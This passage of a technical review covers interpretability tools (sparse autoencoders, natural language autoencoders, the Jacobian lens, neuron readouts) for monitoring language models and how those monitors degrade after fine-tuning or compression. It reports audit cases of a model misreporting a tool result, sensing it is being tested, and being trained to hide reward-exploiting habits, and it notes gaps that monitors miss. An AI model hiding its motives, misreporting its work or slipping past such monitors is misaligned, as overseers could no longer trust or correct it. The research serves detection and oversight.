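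A dictionary can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If people start using a chat model as an agent, its activations will contain features of logs and tool calls that may have been too rare in the SAE's training text to get latents.

Results from *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) allow a rough comparison of these two effects. The researchers trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, using the same general text for both, then ran both SAEs on the chat model:

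| SAE trained on | Text | Variance explained | Rise in the chat model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | General text | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | General text | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | The chat model's answers | 54.4% | 0.30 |
| Base model | The chat model's answers | 49.7% | 0.33 |

Changing the text did more damage than changing the model, although the answers came from only about 50 instructions. An SAE trained on the right model can therefore still be a poor fit for the conversations it has to monitor.

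These figures exclude the tokens with extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and are mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the variance that the base SAE explained on general text fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. Fine-tuning this SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of general text raised the variance explained to 65.4%, close to the result for the chat SAE, which was trained on 800 million tokens.

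Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that success depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. There, base SAEs worked about as well as chat SAEs except at the deepest layer.

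### Training SAEs for chat models

Google trained its first SAEs for chat versions of Gemma on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the models' own responses. Smith and colleagues compared several ways of adding those responses. They trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch, fine-tuned existing ones, and in some runs first reset a share of the latents to random values so they could learn something new. All these SAEs detected harmful intent better than the originals, and no method was consistently better than the others. Resetting latents seemed to make the dictionary less interpretable, perhaps because the reset latents had too little training. The researchers recommend training on general text and then fine-tuning on a little chat data.

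McDougall and colleagues followed this method for Gemma Scope 2, taking users' prompts from two public 2023 collections. Their chat SAEs should therefore suit ordinary conversations, but an agent that spends hours running and repairing code produces very different text.

### Long contexts and reasoning

*Llama Scope* (2024) trained its SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. These increases are modest, and the error had levelled off by then. However, an agent's transcript can be far longer, and it differs from a long document in other ways too.

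How training data is split may also matter. Most SAE training divides text into fixed-length blocks, which can separate an answer from its question. *Breaking the Block* (2025) argues for keeping each conversation whole when training SAEs for chat models.

Some researchers who study reasoning models have trained new SAEs on the models' reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses two SAEs for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one trained on 108 million tokens that include the model's written reasoning and the other on 65 million tokens without it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averages activations over each sentence of reasoning and trains on 430,122 of these averages.

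Labels based on reasoning text need particular care. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers often choose "reasoning" latents because they are more active on reasoning text. Such a latent may respond only to words common in that text, like "wait" or "therefore", and not to how the model reaches its answer.

### Following a model through training

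Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied Gemma Scope 2 to the chat version of Gemma 3 1B before and during short fine-tuning runs. One run used 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After this run, late-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original activations on the same text, but the similarity for latent values was only 0.557. At an early layer, the similarity for latent values was 0.874.

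This gap probably exaggerates the damage. Most activations share a few very large entries, which can keep the similarity of raw activations high even when the other entries change. A small change near a threshold can also switch a latent on or off.

Other studies suggest that most of the change is in a few latents. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE per layer on activations pooled from a small Qwen model and its checkpoints during training on mathematics, so each latent had the same direction throughout. Only about ten latents changed substantially, and the changes were largest in late layers. The latents that became more active mainly represented arithmetic symbols, step breaks and other formatting. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a larger Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small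 subset of latents.

A pooled dictionary is useful for studying a finished training run, but it can't include a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. Du and colleagues also trained theirs only on the last token of each prompt, before the model began to reason, so the results may not hold for long reasoning.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* tests a harsher case, in which Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B go through five rounds of training on text they wrote themselves. The original SAEs fitted each new version worse than they fitted control models trained on human text, and in Gemma the fit worsened most in the late layer. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the difference in reconstruction. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only the best one or few latents still did worse than in the control model, while classifiers that used all the latents did about as well, so the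 information was still present but spread over more latents. Fine-tuning largely fixed this in Gemma. The Pythia result suggests that monitors that read only a few chosen latents could miss more cases even when the fine-tuned SAE reconstructs activations well.

### Compressed models

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared each latent's values in Gemma 2 2B before and after quantization, counting a latent as intact if the correlation was above 0.9. The share of active latents that stayed intact was 99% at 8 bits per weight, 81% at 7, 51% at 6 and 12% at 4. Latents with high peak values were much more likely to stay intact. At 7 bits, the model's predictions were slightly better than before, so a developer who checked only those would have missed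 the damage to the latents. The study used simple rounding, and more careful methods may do less damage.

Variance explained can also hide damage. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5, but the variance explained by the SAE fell only from 99% to 92%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how this measure can mislead. A few extremely large activations can put nearly all the variance along one direction. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

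$$\text{unexplained share of the rest}\approx\frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

When one direction accounts for 99% of the variance in a model's activations, an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained can leave 20% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. A check after an update should therefore measure the error with this direction removed.

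### What to redo after an update

Some model updates are more likely than others to make a monitor less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, then updated the models without changing the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantization and in 43–54% after fine-tuning. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were the least fragile. Duan did not test SAE latents, but a chosen latent also reads along a fixed direction, so it is probably vulnerable in the same way.

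After fine-tuning a model, a developer who relies on a dictionary would need to recheck four things:

- *The dictionary.* A program can run the same texts through both versions of the model and compare the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and each latent's values. If they have changed much, it can fine-tune the old SAE. Starting again from random weights would make most of the old labels useless. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in a second training run.
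- *Labels.* A program can test the old labels on new activations and rewrite those that fail, starting with the latents that changed most. At the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated, relabelling and testing all 262,144 latents would cost about $1,600. The few labels behind important claims still need harder tests, with near misses.
- *Thresholds.* If the behaviour is rare, a program can set a new threshold from ordinary conversations. Measuring how many real cases the monitor catches is harder, because it requires examples of the new model behaving badly. AUROC is no substitute. For Duan's probes for high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 0.117.
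- *Causal checks.* A program can repeat saved ablation and steering tests, but a person should examine any effects that have changed, as they often did during the post-training of Mythos Preview.

If the developer replaces the model with a larger one, the old directions have the wrong number of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn a linear map between the residual streams of two models and use it to transfer an SAE's weights from one to the other. Training an SAE from these weights takes less compute than training one from scratch.

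Duan used a similar map to repair outdated probes without any labelled examples. A program ran the same prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired. The probes for private information and harmful requests recovered almost completely.

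The same method might keep an old SAE usable between rounds of fine-tuning. It would be least reliable for behaviour the update introduced, because the old SAE may have no latent for it and the map is trained to make the new model's activations look like the old model's.

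## Natural-language readouts and neurons as alternatives

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of the latents it learned during training. In 2026, researchers presented several readouts that don't need a dictionary of latents. Some describe an activation in natural language, and others use the model's own neurons.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but rebuilds the activation from a short text instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made one from two altered copies of the model under study. One copy is the activation verbalizer, which Anthropic also used in its audit of Mythos Preview. It turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the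 description and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation. Training lowers the error

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The activation comes from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It replaces a token embedding in the verbalizer's prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads these passages, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

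Neither copy could do this at first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise the information a model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance.

The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward equal to its negative reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep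 the text readable. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, so like SAEs they leave out part of the activation.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 resembles an agent misreporting its test results. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only on the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They used SAE latents to check whether the model had worked out the answer early and relied on it. A latent for numbers ending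 in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more to this early answer than to the tool's result.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the model began to write in it, as if the model represented the user as a native speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

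Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looks for unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. This flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, in which the model never voiced any suspicion, compared with 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing its input as a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

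These rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Sampling more tokens would raise them, and a sample of 50 tokens can miss a brief signal. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged.

### The auditing benchmark

The benchmark is an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers trained it on invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study, that describe 52 biases in the reward models used to train AI systems. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeds if it discovers that the model represents its odd habits as ways to exploit known biases.

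Without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. When the agent could search all of the training data, the NLA still improved its results, but the SAE did not.

The SAE had a disadvantage here. Both tools were trained only on general text, without the invented documents, and in earlier work agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the Oxford study, so the verbalizer might name the study when an activation only hints at it. That would help an auditor find the motive, but would be weaker evidence that the activation itself represented the motive. The results also depended on the layer,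 as an NLA from later in the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

### Fluent but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

A likely reason is that the reward depends on the whole reconstruction, not on whether each claim is true. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king may still improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a false but related claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, and deleting a true claim harmed it most. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were true. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens,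 were more often true.

Readers can check a verbalizer's claims about the text against the text, but they have no similar reference for its claims about the model's reasoning. An SAE latent can have a bad label, but its value is a fixed function of the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

One experiment edited an NLA's description to test whether it captured something that causally affected the model's behaviour. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. This suggests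 that the model did use something the original description captured, though the behaviour was fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public service.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Anthropic introduced a readout that takes far less compute. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure which words an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For a layer $l$, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ would change the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. They average this over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

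$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ and then applying the model's unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Because the lens averages over contexts, it can't detect effects that cancel out across them. If moving an activation along some direction changes the score of "fake" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three contexts, the average is 0.4, so "fake" can appear in the readout. If the changes are 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5, the average is zero and the lens misses the effect, even in the context where it is largest.

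The lens readouts include words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a safety test, readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations included "leverage" and "manipulation", along with "fake" and "fictional". In a model trained to write malicious code, the readouts included "secretly" and "trick".

A word like "trick" is weak evidence of what the model intends. As with active latents, a list of concepts does not show how they combine, so "trick" could refer to the model's plan, a user's plan or a character in a story. The average also describes what the activation would tend to do across many other contexts, so it takes an intervention to show that the activation affects the present answer.

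The lens also misses some of what drives behaviour. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, a model could habitually misreport test results without any word in the readout revealing it. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

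Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, compares the lens with SAEs in his part of the commentary. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones, and thinks the lens will be better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. For example, removing "fake" from the activations might change behaviour mainly because the model can no longer write the word in its reasoning. His team reproduced several of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B but could not reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the model was weaker or because the replication contained mistakes.

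### Reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons between SAEs and neurons were unfair because many used the MLP layer's output, where single entries have no special meaning, instead of the neurons inside the layer.

They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They set every unit outside the set to its average value and measured the model's remaining preference for the right verb. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit at its average and 3.8 with only the chosen set intact, the set has a faithfulness of 95%. Using neurons inside the MLP layers reduced the number of units needed about a hundredfold compared with MLP outputs.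 With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, making them about as sparse as SAE latents.

Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including some for Texas. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. However, they chose these 23 by hand, and 257 neurons are already too many for a person to interpret easily.

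In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition had never been the main cause of unreadable neurons. Cammarata blames the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, on faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable at first, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons learning to detect related patterns during training. For instance, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

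Cammarata treats the positive and negative activity of each neuron in Qwen3-32B as two separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units have one main function. The figure is preliminary and depends on how much weak activity one includes and what qualifies as a single function.

Goodfire's next study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions for strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons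 have several unrelated meanings.

### Objections to the neuron results

The pruning result looks less impressive in absolute numbers. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the largest, that is roughly 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas an SAE typically has 30 to 60 active latents. (SAEs pay for this with reconstruction error.)

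Goodfire's test also left intact an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the test had kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the model routed similar tokens to the same expert.

The description test has the same weakness as the standard test of SAE labels, since random passages seldom include near misses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns a model has to learn from its prompt, because explanations are most needed for unusual inputs.

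Defenders of SAEs can also reply that readable neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a stream of 5,376 numbers, so their directions must overlap. A behaviour may depend on many neurons and attention heads together, and an SAE on the stream can represent that combination with one latent.

Even so, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the output "John" for both.

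### Comparing the readouts

The costs below are for a model like Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with 262,144 latents at one layer.

| | SAE | NLA | Jacobian lens | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost | Training on billions of activations, then labelling | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Gradients from 10 to 1,000 prompts | Labelling only |
| Added compute per token | About 5% | About 500 times the model's own | About 5% | Almost none |
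| Finding the unexpected | Depends on which latents exist | Strongest on the auditing benchmark | Good for one-word concepts | Promising in fine-tuned models |
| Ease of checking | Fixed calculation, uncertain label | Readable, but can invent details | Fixed calculation, ambiguous words | Exact value, uncertain label |
| Automated monitoring | Practical | Only for selected tokens | Practical | Practical, but weaker than trained classifiers |

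Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 processors. Reading one activation then requires generating about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens is the easiest of the trained readouts to set up. Nanda's team fitted one to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts. Reading its whole vocabulary takes about as much compute as running the SAE, because Gemma 3's vocabulary has about as many entries as the SAE has features (262,000), but a monitor could track a few chosen words with almost no compute.

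The model computes its neurons' activations anyway, so reading them adds no reconstruction error and requires no retraining when the model is updated, although the neurons' labels may go out of date. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated 2024 prices, labelling and testing all 1.3 million neurons would cost about $8,000. Agents that run experiments, like those Goodfire used, would probably cost more.

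*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes detectors built from neurons chosen without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than trained classifiers. A linear probe therefore remains the natural choice for reading every token when the behaviour is known. An NLA is more useful for examining the few passages that a probe or latent has flagged, as in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.
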